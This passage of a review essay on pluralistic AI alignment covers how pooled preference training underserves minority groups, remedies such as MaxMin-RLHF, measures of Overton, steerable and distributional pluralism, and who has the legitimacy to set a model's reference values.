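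Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the pooled reward as the utility of a "mythical user" and ask how well it serves real users on average. If people choose an answer worth 1 to them over an answer worth 0 in 99.3% of comparisons, and each person makes one comparison, their bound implies that no training method can guarantee more than about 40% of the best achievable average utility. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats on average, attains the best possible guarantee. Ordinary RLHF can do far worse, depending on how developers sample the pairs of answers that people compare. These results undermine the defence that pooling at least maximises average utility, but they describe worst cases and don't measure how much utility a typical chatbot loses.

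Developers can detect some of this averaging without knowing who the groups are. Siththaranjan and colleagues fit a range of scores to each answer instead of a single score, and treat a wide range as a sign of disagreement. They tested this on a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which half the comparisons concern helpfulness and half concern harmlessness. An ordinary reward model trained on both halves scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of the prompts designed to trick a chatbot, compared with 4% when trained on harmlessness alone. In one version of their method, judging answers by the low end of the range instead of the average cut the rate from 32% to 13%, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness. Judging by the low end worked here because caution was the right response to a harmful request, but developers cannot tell from a wide range alone which side should prevail.

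### A gap that more data cannot close

Chakraborty and colleagues measure a group's loss from pooling by its alignment gap. This is the reward, after the penalty, that the group would get from a model trained for it alone, minus what it gets from the pooled model. They prove a lower bound:

gapᵤ ≥ C εᵤ² (1 − λᵤ)².

(The printed theorem omits both squares, but its proof requires them.) The gap is larger for groups with more distinctive preferences (εᵤ) and for groups with a smaller share of the data (λᵤ). In the joke example, when every person counts equally, each camp's loss equals (1 − λᵤ)², which is 0.444 for the minority and 0.111 for the majority.

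The proof assumes a linear reward, meaning that an answer's score is a weighted sum of its numerical features. It also assumes that the group is distinctive, in the sense that some other group's preferences are further from its own than from any third group's. With only two groups, both qualify if their preferences differ at all. If the preferences of three groups lie along a line, the middle group never qualifies, however small it is.

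The constant C is

C = m / (64 β² L D²),

where D limits the size of the features, m measures how well they cover every direction, and β is the strength of the penalty. L is one divided by a lower limit on the probability that the model gives to any answer. Since a language model gives most long texts a minuscule probability, L is enormous and C is close to zero. The theorem is therefore evidence that a gap exists, but it is no use for estimating its size.

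Chakraborty and colleagues call this an "impossibility result" because the gap remains even with unlimited data. Their proof sets the error from limited sampling to zero, so the remaining gap comes from the target itself, as it did for the unanimous and the divided group. But they measure the gap against a model made for one group alone. When two groups want different answers, no shared model can match both groups' separate models, including any shared model they propose.

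### How the test set can hide the loss

They also tested pooling by using GPT-4, then a leading OpenAI model, to simulate two groups of annotators. One group preferred answers that an elementary school pupil could easily understand, and the other preferred answers that only a PhD student in the field could understand. They trained a reward model on each of several mixtures of the two groups' preferences and measured how often it predicted each group's choices.

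The last column of this table is a new calculation, which weights the two groups' accuracies 10 to 1.

| Training ratio | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Total, evenly split test set | Total, 10:1 test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 | 0.686 | 0.671 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 | 0.608 | 0.706 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 | 0.588 | 0.699 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 | 0.568 | 0.689 |

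At a ratio of 2 to 1, about three quarters of the minority's loss had already occurred, and the reward model predicted the minority's choices slightly worse than a coin toss would. The majority gained much less than the minority lost, and the model's accuracy on the majority's choices did not rise further as the majority's share of the data grew.

On the evenly split test set, total accuracy falls from 0.686 for the balanced model to 0.568 for the most skewed one, a drop that is easy to notice. But developers who recruit annotators at 10 to 1 will probably set aside test data from the same pool. On that test set, the most skewed model scores 0.689 and the balanced model scores 0.671, so developers who relied on the results would miss the loss and conclude that balancing the data had made the reward model worse. The skewed model scores higher whenever the minority makes up less than about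 14% of the test set.

### MaxMin-RLHF

The proposed remedy, MaxMin-RLHF, applies worst-group training to rewards. It first has to find the groups, for which it uses expectation-maximisation, a method that alternates between guessing who belongs together and refitting the models:

1. Start with one reward model for each presumed group.
2. Assign each annotator to the reward model that best predicts their choices.
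3. Retrain each reward model on the annotators assigned to it, and return to step 2 until the assignments stop changing.

The algorithm then trains the language model in small steps. At each step, it finds the group with the lowest expected reward and adjusts the model to raise that reward.

The algorithm sorted all the simulated annotators correctly after four rounds. The researchers then trained Tulu2-7B, a small open model of the time, and had GPT-4 compare its answers with those of the original Tulu2-7B on 50 prompts. The table shows the percentage of comparisons the trained model won.

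| Group's preference | MaxMin-RLHF | Single reward, 1:1 data | Single reward, 10:1 data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 57.5 | 56.0 | 55.1 |
| Expert | 60.0 | 52.0 | 45.1 |
| Concise | 54.5 | 53.7 | 54.0 |
| Detailed | 56.0 | 54.0 | 46.0 |
| Friendly | 57.8 | 55.9 | 56.0 |
| Unfriendly | 55.6 | 52.6 | 45.0 |

MaxMin-RLHF beats the single reward model trained on 10:1 data by 10 to 15 points for the second group in each pair. However, its reward models were trained on data from equal numbers of annotators in each group, so the fair comparison is with the single reward model trained on 1:1 data. MaxMin-RLHF's advantage over that model is less than three points in five of the six rows, and with only 50 prompts, a win rate has a standard error of roughly seven points. Most of the improvement in the table could therefore come from balancing the data, which needs no new algorithm.

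The groups in the experiment were also unusually easy to find, because there were two sharply different kinds of annotator and the researchers told the algorithm to look for two. Real people may belong to several groups or to none, and many datasets contain little data from each person. Gölz and colleagues write that there is "no hope" of clustering people who are anonymous and make only one comparison each.

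### Comparing one group's reward with another's

To find the worst-off group, the algorithm has to compare rewards between groups, but the Bradley–Terry model only determines differences in reward between answers within a group. Adding 10 to every reward in one group doesn't change the group's predicted choices, but it could make that group appear the best-off. In *MPO*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025) warn that if one group's rewards are lower than all the others' for every answer, that group will largely determine the result, so they first put the rewards on a common scale.

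The choice of reward scale can reverse the outcome even when the annotators' choices stay the same. Suppose the group that wants the joke picks it over a refusal 99% of the time, while the other group picks the refusal 73% of the time. The fitted reward differences are 4.6 and 1.0. Some methods subtract each group's lowest reward, so that its worst answer scores zero. If we ignore the penalty, maximising the smaller of the two groups' expected rewards then gives the joke a probability of 0.18. The scaling that Wang and colleagues use comes close to subtracting each group's highest reward when the penalty is weak, and the probability becomes 0.82.

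A difference of 4.6 is also hard to interpret. People in the first camp may care more about the answer, or they may have clicked more carefully. A group with weak preferences and a group that chooses carelessly can produce the same reward model, so the max-min rule can't reliably distinguish sincere answers from careless ones.

Wang and colleagues also show that, after scaling, the max-min objective is equivalent to choosing the least favourable group weights λ and then multiplying the groups' separate models, each raised to the power of its weight. Multiplication favours answers that no group strongly rejects. Suppose one group's model assigns probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01 to the full joke, the mild joke and the refusal, and the other group's model assigns them 0.01, 0.39 and 0.60. With equal weights, the combined model writes the mild joke 72% of the time.

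This compromise is attractive when both camps are reasonable, but the same rule would also compromise with a camp whose preferences are cruel or dangerous. The unfriendly group in the experiment shows that the objective does not depend on people's reasons for their preferences. Annotators can also gain influence by exaggerating their dissatisfaction. Developers can exclude some preferences or limit a group's weight, but then they are setting the reference distribution themselves.

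### When the group is known but small

In *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) add the group's name to the prompt and train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. As in agnostic training, groups with higher losses get more weight. Naming the groups avoids having to guess them, and the model can learn different answers for different groups.

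Ramesh and colleagues tested their method on Gemma-2B, a small Google model, with survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. The method improved results for the worst-served country and narrowed the differences between countries. The starting model had already done poorly on the two countries that the method gave extra weight, so unequal numbers of examples were not the only cause of the differences. The researchers treated the most popular answer in each country as the preferred one, which leaves minority opinions within each country unrepresented. They also report that their method has no significant advantage when the groups are equally large and equally difficult.

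Separate reward models fail in a different way when a group is small. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (*SharedRep-RLHF*, 2025) repeated an early MaxMin-RLHF experiment on film reviews and found that the minority needed about 20% of the data before its results came close to the majority's. The objective protects a small group, but the algorithm has too few comparisons to learn what that group wants. Their alternative learns features of good answers from everyone's data, then uses those features to model each group's preferences.

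In a test on school mathematics, the simulated majority wanted short solutions and the minority wanted step-by-step explanations in a Socratic style. The table shows the minority's average score, where higher is better.

| Minority's share of the data | MaxMin-RLHF | Shared features |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.296 | 0.270 |

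Sharing helped the minority when it was small but hurt it slightly at 15% and above. One plausible reason is that a group with almost no data benefits from features learned mostly from the majority, while a group with enough data does better with features learned from its own.

### Evidence from real people

Most of these experiments simulated their groups, but real groups also disagree. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) collected 27,375 ratings of chatbot answers from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher on emotional awareness than white participants did. Models fine-tuned on different groups' ratings behaved differently.

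Some preferences never reach the reward model, because annotators can only choose among the answers they see. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* gives the example of a user who tells a chatbot about struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith and others a secular one, but if every candidate is secular, the comparisons won't show this disagreement. The study surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and tested 21 language models on the same everyday prompts. The models' English answers matched the values of only 41% of people. In 60% to 80% of cases, none of a model's four candidates expressed traditional values, or none stressed economic and physical security.

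Drawing candidates from all 21 models did not solve the problem, but asking one model to write four answers that "represent diverse values" raised the share of sets with a traditional answer from 15% to 60%. All four training methods in the study then learned each set of values better, an improvement that reweighting groups cannot achieve.

Recruiting more annotators from a neglected group may not be enough either. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026), a study of content moderation, found that the number of annotators from a group did not predict how closely models matched that group's judgements. Models from different organisations showed almost the same gap, which suggests that the bias arises before fine-tuning, probably from the web text developers first train them on.

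Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, return to the assumption that everyone must get the same answer. Their algorithm needs only one comparison per person, but it must know which groups each person belongs to, and these can overlap. It compares each group's result with the best that any fixed mixture of answers could give that group, which avoids judging one group's reward against another's. The guarantee is weaker for small groups, because the error shrinks as the number of comparisons from a group grows.

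They tested it on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, grouped by traits such as age, gender and coffee expertise. Each person's ratings produced one simulated comparison for training. For the worst-served group, the best fixed mixture of coffees would have earned ratings 1.28 times as high as the mixture that Nash learning chose for everyone. With the new algorithm, the ratio fell to 1.08. Serving the four coffees at random gave a ratio of 1.12, so Nash learning left the worst-served group worse off than random serving did, even though it raised average satisfaction.

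## What pluralistic alignment still has to specify

Most methods described so far are meant to find one answer, or one mixture of answers, to give everybody. In pluralistic alignment, researchers try to build models that represent disagreement instead of averaging it away. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguished three ways for a model to do this, and later researchers have largely kept its terms.

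*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of the field by Wu and Bodhwani (2026), uses the example question "Should the city expand car-free streets?", which shows how the three differ. In the example, 50% of people want to expand them broadly, 30% want to expand them with exemptions, and 20% want to keep the current access for cars.

- Overton pluralism means presenting every reasonable answer, so the reply would set out all three positions. (In political science, the Overton window is the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time.)
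- Steerable pluralism means faithfully following a stated perspective. If a user asks the model to put access for people with limited mobility first, its answer should follow from that priority.
- Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as a particular population does. If many people asked the question, half of them would get a reply in favour of broad expansion and a fifth would get one in favour of keeping cars.

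Sorensen and colleagues say that one model may be unable to do all of this at once, and that they did not set out to decide whom a model should be aligned to. Wu and Bodhwani address this gap by separating the aim, which is what a model should do with disagreement, from the human reference, which is the people whose judgments define success. Of the 70 works they collected up to October 2026, only 29 state both an aim and an empirical human reference. Many of the other 41 concern abstract values, invented personas or individual users and make no claim about a population, so not all of them are defective. But nobody can check whether a model represents people's views without knowing which people it is supposed to represent.

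### Which views are reasonable

Sorensen and colleagues define an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths" of the population would agree with it. Developers may also exclude answers on other grounds, such as safety. One way to find the reasonable answers is to survey people and set a minimum level of support, but someone has to choose whom to survey and how much support to require.

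Suppose a view needs at least 25% support to count as reasonable. Keeping car access, which 20% of the city supports, would not qualify. But if a fifth of residents live in the outer districts, that 20% could be made up of 60% support there and 10% elsewhere. A model made for the outer districts under the same rule would then have to include the view, because support there is above the minimum.

Wu and Bodhwani describe two measures for Overton pluralism. Coverage is the share of the reference views that a reply includes, and validity is the share of the reply's views that belong to the reference. If all three positions count as reasonable, a reply that includes them all scores 1 on both. If keeping car access does not count as reasonable, the same reply's validity drops to 2/3, and a reply scores 1 on both only if it includes the other two positions and leaves that one out.

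The best-known test of coverage, *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2026), used a US-representative sample of 1,208 people as the reference for eight models on 60 questions. The models' average scores were between 0.35 and 0.41 out of 1, so they left out much of what the participants thought. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) found that models covered less of a crowd's range of opinion once a user's own belief was revealed.

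A developer can avoid surveys by starting from a list of values. *VISPA* (Zheng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses 31 values from psychology, moral philosophy, cultural research and AI safety. For each question, a classifier picks the six most relevant values, a model writes a comment from the standpoint of each, and another model combines the comments. For all seven models in the main comparison, this method covered more of the benchmark's values on health questions than the unmodified model did. But a position that follows from none of the 31 values is unlikely to appear, so the list limits which positions are represented, much as the choice of survey population would.

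Perhaps nobody needs to rule on what is reasonable, because people who disagree about an issue may still agree about what makes a good answer to it. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide strong evidence for this in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*. They consider only answers for which no alternative would please one side more without pleasing the other less. They define the neutral answer as the one among these that the two sides approve of most equally. They had 7,434 Americans rate answers on 20 divisive issues, such as abortion and gun control. Some answers were models' ordinary replies, some argued for one side, and some gave each side a short paragraph.

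The balanced answers most often came closest to meeting the definition. On average, the two sides' approval of them differed by less than 5%, and people's approval of them was less than 10% lower than for answers that took their own side. A one-sided answer would not meet the definition, whether or not anyone judged it unreasonable.

Somebody still has to define the sides for the test. Stray and colleagues divided people by their answers to one survey question per issue. On car-free streets, a yes-or-no question would put people who want exemptions on the same side as people who want broad expansion, so the test would not measure each group's approval separately. Stray and colleagues also mention that some people may prefer approval in proportion to each side's size, which would bring back the choice of weights. They deliberately chose disputes about values, such as carbon taxes, rather than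 disputes about facts, such as whether the climate is changing. If one side holds a false belief, the answer with the most equal approval might treat that belief as an open question.

### Who judges whether a model is faithful

A request to put people with limited mobility first can support opposite decisions about traffic on a street. One person might conclude that cars must stay so that passengers can get to the door, and another that removing traffic would make the street safer for wheelchair users. If the model is meant to represent people with limited mobility, the developers have to find out what those people think.

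Wu and Bodhwani suggest checking whether the instruction brings the model's answers closer to the group's. Their measure is

Δ = D(P₀, P_H) − D(P_s, P_H),

where P_H is the distribution of the group's answers, P₀ is the model's distribution without the instruction, P_s is its distribution with the instruction, and D is a distance between distributions. One such distance is total variation, which is half the sum of the differences between the shares.

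Suppose 20% of people with limited mobility want broad expansion, 60% want exemptions and 20% want to keep car access. Without the instruction, the model gives these answers 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, a distance of 0.3 from the group's distribution. With the instruction, it gives them 0%, 20% and 80% of the time, a distance of 0.6. Δ is −0.3, so the instruction had a large effect and made the model less representative of the group.

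Developers often use another language model as the judge, which introduces its own errors. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) had several models rate how strongly texts expressed a value, from −10 (strongly against) to 10 (strongly for). In 48% of cases, different models disagreed about whether the same text was for or against the value (their ratings had opposite signs). Ranking texts against each other cut this to 29%, which is still high, and agreed better with human labels.

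People who ask for help expressing their own views can judge the result themselves. A resident who wants a letter to the council knows what it should argue and can correct a draft that gets this wrong, so there is no need for an outside reference. This reasoning is less convincing for an organisation, because its past decisions may not match its stated policy.

In *Whose Alignment?*, Weller and Barkett (2026) tested whether language models decide cases the way an organisation does. They used a statistical model to estimate how much weight the organisation's past decisions gave to each feature of a case, and did the same for a language model's decisions. They then compared the two lists of weights using cosine similarity, where 1 means a perfect match.

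Across ten models, the similarity ranged from −0.21 to 0.84 for 1,000 European Court of Human Rights decisions on the right to a fair trial. Describing the court's weights in the prompt raised the similarity for eight models. The largest rise, 0.91, was for GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model that had started with the lowest similarity.

The results were very different for a German bank's old credit decisions. Across five models, the similarity began between −0.25 and 0.06 and never exceeded 0.21 after the prompt described the bank's weights. The bank had given some weight to applicants' sex and marital status and to whether they were foreign workers. With the description in the prompt, the models relied more on legitimate features such as the length of the loan. But four of the five models relied less on foreign-worker status, and reliance on sex and marital status hardly changed.

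Training against discrimination could explain this pattern, but Weller and Barkett say that the models may be unable to adopt an arbitrary policy. The models also did badly at the task itself. They agreed with the bank in 44% to 54% of cases, and guessing would have scored about 50% because half of the cases were good risks and half were bad. A simple statistical model reached 71.5%.

Even with a perfectly steerable model, the bank would have to choose a reference, which could be its past decisions, its stated ethical commitments or current law. Weller and Barkett point out that these may conflict. A model that copied the past decisions exactly might reproduce the discrimination in them.

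### Which population, and when

Distributional pluralism requires judgement about which population, date and question wording to use. Once somebody has fixed these, little judgement remains, because a survey can estimate the share of people who hold a view. For car-free streets, the population could be only the city's residents, or it could include commuters who drive in. Residents might also answer differently before and after a trial closure. For a general assistant like ChatGPT, Sorensen and colleagues ask "who is the target distribution?" and leave the question open.

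A model can match a population's overall answers without matching the answers of the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani construct an extreme case with two equally large groups, which could be cyclists and drivers. Suppose 80% of cyclists and 20% of drivers want more car-free streets, but the model predicts 20% for cyclists and 80% for drivers. Its prediction for the whole city is 50%, which is correct. Measured by total variation, its error is zero for the city and 0.6 for each group, so a council that checked only the total would miss the errors. The case is hypothetical and shows that such errors are possible, but it doesn't show that they are common.

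A model can also leave out a view entirely and still have a small error. In another of Wu and Bodhwani's examples, people choose three answers in shares of 70%, 20% and 10%, and a model predicts 70%, 30% and 0%. The distance is only 0.1, but the model gives no weight to the answer that one person in ten chose.

Ordinary preference training seems to move models away from distributional pluralism. Sorensen and colleagues used international opinion surveys to compare models before and after such training. For one version of Meta's Llama 2, the distance from Americans' answers rose from 0.37 to 0.53. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, found that much of the loss of variety in answers to open-ended questions came from dropping irrelevant or unhelpful content and from combining points previously spread over several answers. The trained models gave longer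 replies that each covered more points. Whether this made them more or less pluralistic depends on which kind of pluralism is the aim.

Training can also bring a model's answers closer to a population's. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) trained a very small Llama model on the shares of Americans who chose each answer to political survey questions. The average distance from the public's answers was 0.22 before training and 0.13 afterwards on questions the model had not seen. Training on one topic improved the match on nearly every other topic, especially related ones, such as politics and trust in institutions.

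There were side effects. The model did worse on a test of general knowledge, and a second model, which Jo trained on answers from the game show *Family Feud*, told jokes without punchlines. Jo measured how well the answers matched those of the public overall, not those of separate groups, so the experiment can't rule out the kind of error in the example of cyclists and drivers.

### Models made for single countries

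*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can learn the values of particular countries. The researchers began with a survey of values in 92 countries and chose 100 respondents from each of 20 countries, matching the national mix of age, sex and education. Language models turned each person's answers into everyday dilemmas, each with a reply the person would supposedly prefer and one they would not. The researchers used these dilemmas and replies to train separate versions of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe.

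For the automated test, they gave the models 900 new dilemmas and had another language model score the replies on nine cultural dimensions, such as attitudes to hierarchy and to planning ahead. They compared these scores with each country's scores in an older study. The average error was lower than the original model's in all five countries, with reductions ranging from 15.7% in Japan to 27.7% in India.

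People from three of the countries also compared pairs of replies without knowing which model had produced each one. When the alternative came from the original model, they picked the country model's reply as more typical of their country's values about 66% of the time. The figure was 72% in India, 71% in Japan and 58% in Brazil, where the result could be due to chance. The researchers had selected the 36 dilemmas on which the two models' scores differed most, so the preference would probably be weaker on ordinary dilemmas. When the alternative came from models trained on the preference data from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, participants picked the country model's reply 57% of the time overall, which was not statistically significant.

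These results are encouraging, but "India" refers to different people at different stages. The training data came from a cross-section of the population, the scores on cultural dimensions came from middle managers, and the people who compared replies tended to be young and male. The researchers asked this last group what was typical of their country, not what they personally agreed with. A model could match one of these references well and another badly.

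The country models also differed from each other much less than the countries do. They preserved only about 18% of the variation between the countries' scores, or 30% with a different training method. A model can therefore move closer to its own country's values without reproducing most of what distinguishes that country from others.

### What surveys can't supply

Pluralistic aims matter most for small groups, but surveys measure those groups least precisely. If 100 people split evenly on a question, the 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way. For an evenly split subgroup of 20, it is about 22 points. If a model's prediction is 15 points away from such a subgroup's answers, the gap may come from sampling error rather than the model. Statisticians can make the estimate more stable by using data from larger groups, but this usually pulls a small group's estimate towards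 everyone else's. Wu and Bodhwani recommend reporting each group's size and the uncertainty, and they warn that dividing people into ever finer groups can produce apparent differences that aren't real.

A survey answer also differs from a considered view about how an assistant should behave. Someone who tells an interviewer that family matters more than work has not said what a chatbot should advise a daughter who gets a job offer abroad. In PLURAL, language models supplied the missing detail by writing the dilemmas and both replies. Asking the same people again can show whether their answers are stable, but not which answer they would stand by after hearing the other side.

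Faithful data can also contain prejudice. Agarwal and colleagues deliberately left the survey's values unchanged, so if a respondent thought that men should have more right to a job than women, or that bribery was justifiable, the training data included a defence of that position. The country models' views on gender equality moved little on average, and the researchers suggest that the original model's safety training may have limited the change. They ask whether closer agreement with some countries on this subject would be faithful representation or "the reproduction of harmful bias".

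Wu and Bodhwani propose separating the description of what people believe from the decision about how to act on it. This works well for factual errors. Suppose 30% of residents believe that car-free streets have halved local shops' sales, but the shops' accounts show no change. A model can report both the belief and the accounts. If it gave the belief as its answer 30% of the time, it would match the population but misinform nearly a third of the people who asked.

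The same separation helps less with prejudice. A researcher studying attitudes to women's employment needs a model to describe those attitudes accurately, but an employer who uses it to choose staff needs it to apply some standard. The employer cannot decide whether to follow an attitude just by knowing how common it is.

### Separate models for separate groups

If groups want different things, developers could give each group its own model. This would solve the "tea at six" problem and settle the argument about the religious joke for people who want to read it in private. One person's joke need not affect another person's assistant, so there is no reason to average their preferences.

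For larger groups, separate models reduce the conflict but do not remove it. A model for India has to answer people who disagree about religion, politics and family, and its developers must still decide how to weight them. They could divide the country by region, then by faith and age, until every user had a personal model. Each division would reduce disagreement within a group, but would also leave less data for learning what the group wants. A separate model also may not represent its group. According to Agarwal and colleagues, earlier research found that models built for particular regions often learned the local language but still reflected American values.

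Stray and colleagues also argue that people who hear only from their own side's source may lose a shared basis for argument. They would therefore prefer one source of information that everyone trusts to several that are each trusted by a different hostile group. They accept that some AI systems should argue for a cause, and ask only that a number of widely used ones be trusted by people who disagree with each other. They found that balanced answers lost little approval, which suggests that widely trusted systems could attract users on both sides.

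Other conflicts would remain even if every user had a perfect personal model, because they are about something the users share. The cyclists' model could argue well for closing a street to cars, and the drivers' model equally well for keeping it open, but the council would still have to choose. Similarly, members of an online forum can have different assistants, but a model that moderates the forum must either leave a post visible to the other members or remove it. A hospital model that decides who sees a doctor first can't follow each patient's view of who is most urgent.

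A model's answer can also affect people who never use it. In the credit example, the bank is the user, and steering the model faithfully to the bank's policy may harm applicants who had no say in it. Even the joke is no longer private if the user posts it where believers will read it.

Finally, some limits have to hold for every user. If one group's model refuses to explain how to make a dangerous pathogen but another group's model explains it, the refusal protects nobody. Sorensen and colleagues accept this when they argue for models that can follow many perspectives "within an acceptable range". Somebody has to set that range, and users who disagree with it can't avoid it by switching to another group's model.

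## Who may set the reference, and by what procedure

People who object to a limit that applies to every user may object to the limit itself or to the company's right to set it. The second objection concerns procedural legitimacy, which is the standing a decision gets from who made it and how, rather than from its content.

Suppose five hospitals jointly train a model that decides which patients see a specialist first. In one version, the largest hospital writes the validation set alone and tells nobody. Its doctors work carefully, and when the other four hospitals see the set, they can't suggest any improvement. In another version, the five hospitals write the set together. Each has a vote, the same information and time to object, and patients take part as well, but they include too few cases of a rare disease.

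In the first version, the four smaller hospitals have a complaint even though they like the result, because the largest hospital alone made a decision that belonged to all of them, and it could do so again with a worse set. In the second version, the hospital that sees most of the rare cases can argue that the set is a mistake, but it has a reason to work with the set until the next vote because it had a fair chance to persuade the others. If patients were dying because of the mistake, though, no one would be obliged to wait, even though the vote was fair.

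Legitimacy also differs from accuracy. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) attributes part of the success of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, to its narrow target, which researchers could state formally. Biologists can check a prediction by measuring the protein, so they don't need to vote on the answer, but measurement can't show whether a shared assistant should write a joke about a religion.

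Acceptance is also not enough to make a reference legitimate. Users may accept one because they have never heard of it or have no alternative product, and people who lose a fair vote may resent the result for years.

### Who has a claim to decide

In 1689 the philosopher John Locke argued that people are by nature free and equal, so nobody can gain authority over them without their consent. Contributors to a model could adapt the idea:

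1. Nobody may direct another person's work without that person's consent.
2. By choosing the reference, the evaluator decides what the contributors' work is for and how much of it counts.
3. The evaluator therefore needs the contributors' consent to the reference.

Asking contributors for consent suits hospitals, which can read a contract and refuse to sign it, better than it suits paid annotators. David Hume, objecting to theories like Locke's in 1748, compared a poor labourer who stays in his country to a man carried aboard a ship asleep, who can leave only by jumping into the sea. An annotator who needs the wages has more choice than that, but clicking "I agree" is still weak evidence of support for the reference. Many people whose writing trained current models were never asked to agree, since developers often collected it without consent or payment, as LaCroix notes. Contributors also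 can't consent for anyone else. If every southern phone owner agreed to "drink", northerners who bought the phone later would have no more reason to accept it.

A wider principle gives a say to everyone the model affects. Nautilus' *Who should make the rules that govern AI?* endorses it, but admits that it is hard to gather views from across the world and to keep doing so as views change. LaCroix argues for it using the economist's term "principal", someone who delegates a task to an agent. A model has many principals and can serve one well and another badly, so calling it aligned makes no sense without saying for whom. LaCroix separates those who build, deploy, regulate or use a system from those who only live with its effects, and expects the most serious failures where these are different people. In the earlier credit example, the bank is in the first group and the applicants are in the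 second.

Groups can each have a say without having an equal say. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* draws on the philosopher John Broome's view that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength. An applicant who could lose a home loan would then count for more than a customer who finds the bank's website slow. Somebody still has to judge how strong each claim is, and the parties will often disagree about that too.

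Rawls, in his later book *Political Liberalism* (1993), asked what justification people owe each other when they disagree about religion and morality. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. In a free society, reasonable people will always hold different moral and religious views.
2. Political power is the power of free and equal citizens over one another, so those who use it owe everyone a justification.
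3. A justification that works only for believers in one doctrine fails everybody else.
4. Power is therefore legitimate only under basic principles that all citizens can reasonably be expected to accept.

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas also made validity depend on what everyone affected could agree to, but he thought people must actually hold the discussion, without coercion and with nobody shut out. A conscientious official could try to apply Rawls's test without consulting anyone, but on Habermas's view that isn't enough, because the official can't know in advance which objections other people would raise.

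In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) brought this tradition to AI and argued that the main task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection, rather than the true ones. Gabriel considered Rawls's veil of ignorance as one method. According to *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, the public can evaluate principles chosen this way more easily than a large dataset of individual choices. In its five studies with 2,508 people, those who didn't know their own position more often chose to have an AI system help the worst-off. But participants could choose only among principles the researchers had written.

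Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, make the case for fair processes more directly:

1. Standards such as "follow human intentions" or "be helpful, honest and harmless" don't tell a model enough when several parties want different things.
2. They also fail to justify the model's behaviour to the people it influences, who have different beliefs about what is valuable.
3. Principles that come out of a fair process can supply both the guidance and the justification.
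4. Those principles are therefore the right target for alignment.

LaCroix replies that a fair process settles only part of the problem, because the training objective may still capture the agreed principles badly and outsiders may be unable to check. These points don't refute Gabriel and Keeling, whose conclusion is about what developers should aim for, not whether they will succeed. LaCroix also objects that differences in power, expertise and access to information give some participants more influence than others, so it's unclear whether any real institution can be fully fair. This objection does threaten the third premise. A defender can answer that fairness comes in degrees, and that a process that reduces these differences has a better claim than one that ignores them.

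Evaluators' strongest argument is responsibility. If courts and customers hold a company to account for what its model does, the company needs enough control to prevent harm. That supports a veto over dangerous behaviour, but gives little support for a final say on jokes. Expertise justifies less than it seems to. A cardiologist reads heart scans better than a lawyer does, but as the philosopher David Estlund argued in *Democratic Authority* (2008), knowing better doesn't by itself give anyone authority over others. People who disagree about values also tend to disagree about who is an expert on them.

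Owning a model entitles a company to use it for its own purposes, just as a clinic may buy whatever records suit its patients. But ownership doesn't give the company authority over other people, and a claim based on ownership gets weaker as the model becomes harder for them to avoid.

### When an evaluator can remove its own critics

These arguments all depend on people being able to object to a reference and still take part. They may not be able to here, because the same data can be used both to define good behaviour and to determine whose input counts as good.

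Suppose a panel of 100 people labels data, and every two years it votes on whether to keep its reference. Sixty members would allow the religious joke and 40 would refuse it, and the evaluator starts with a reference that refuses it. Each year, half of the members who disagree with the reference fail quality control and leave. By the time of the vote, 15 of the 60 remain along with all of the 40, so 73% support a reference that most of the original panel opposed. If the evaluator had started with the opposite reference, 86% would support that one. The vote is not evidence for either reference, because it would confirm whichever one the evaluator started with.

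LaCroix describes a loop like this in predictive policing. Arrest records show where police have worked as much as where crime has happened. Police who use a model trained on them return to the same neighbourhoods and make more arrests there. Testing the model on those new arrests would make its forecasts look accurate, and the residents are the least able to correct it.

Such a loop is objectionable when the reference contains contested values, the filter counts disagreement about them as poor work, and the people it removes have to live with the model but lose their means of challenging it. Removing one of these conditions usually makes the filter harmless. An annotator removed for failing attention checks that both camps accept can't object that the filter penalised their values. A company may hire labellers to apply its published policy and dismiss those who won't, as long as it doesn't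 present their labels as public opinion. And the panel could stop paying members for labels it can't use but let them keep their votes.

Evaluators can abuse the first of these exceptions by calling a disputed answer a fact, so someone else must be able to inspect the answer key. Saboteurs are a harder case because a dishonest person may be right about a flaw in the reference. A project can close their accounts and still read their complaints.

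### What companies have asked the public

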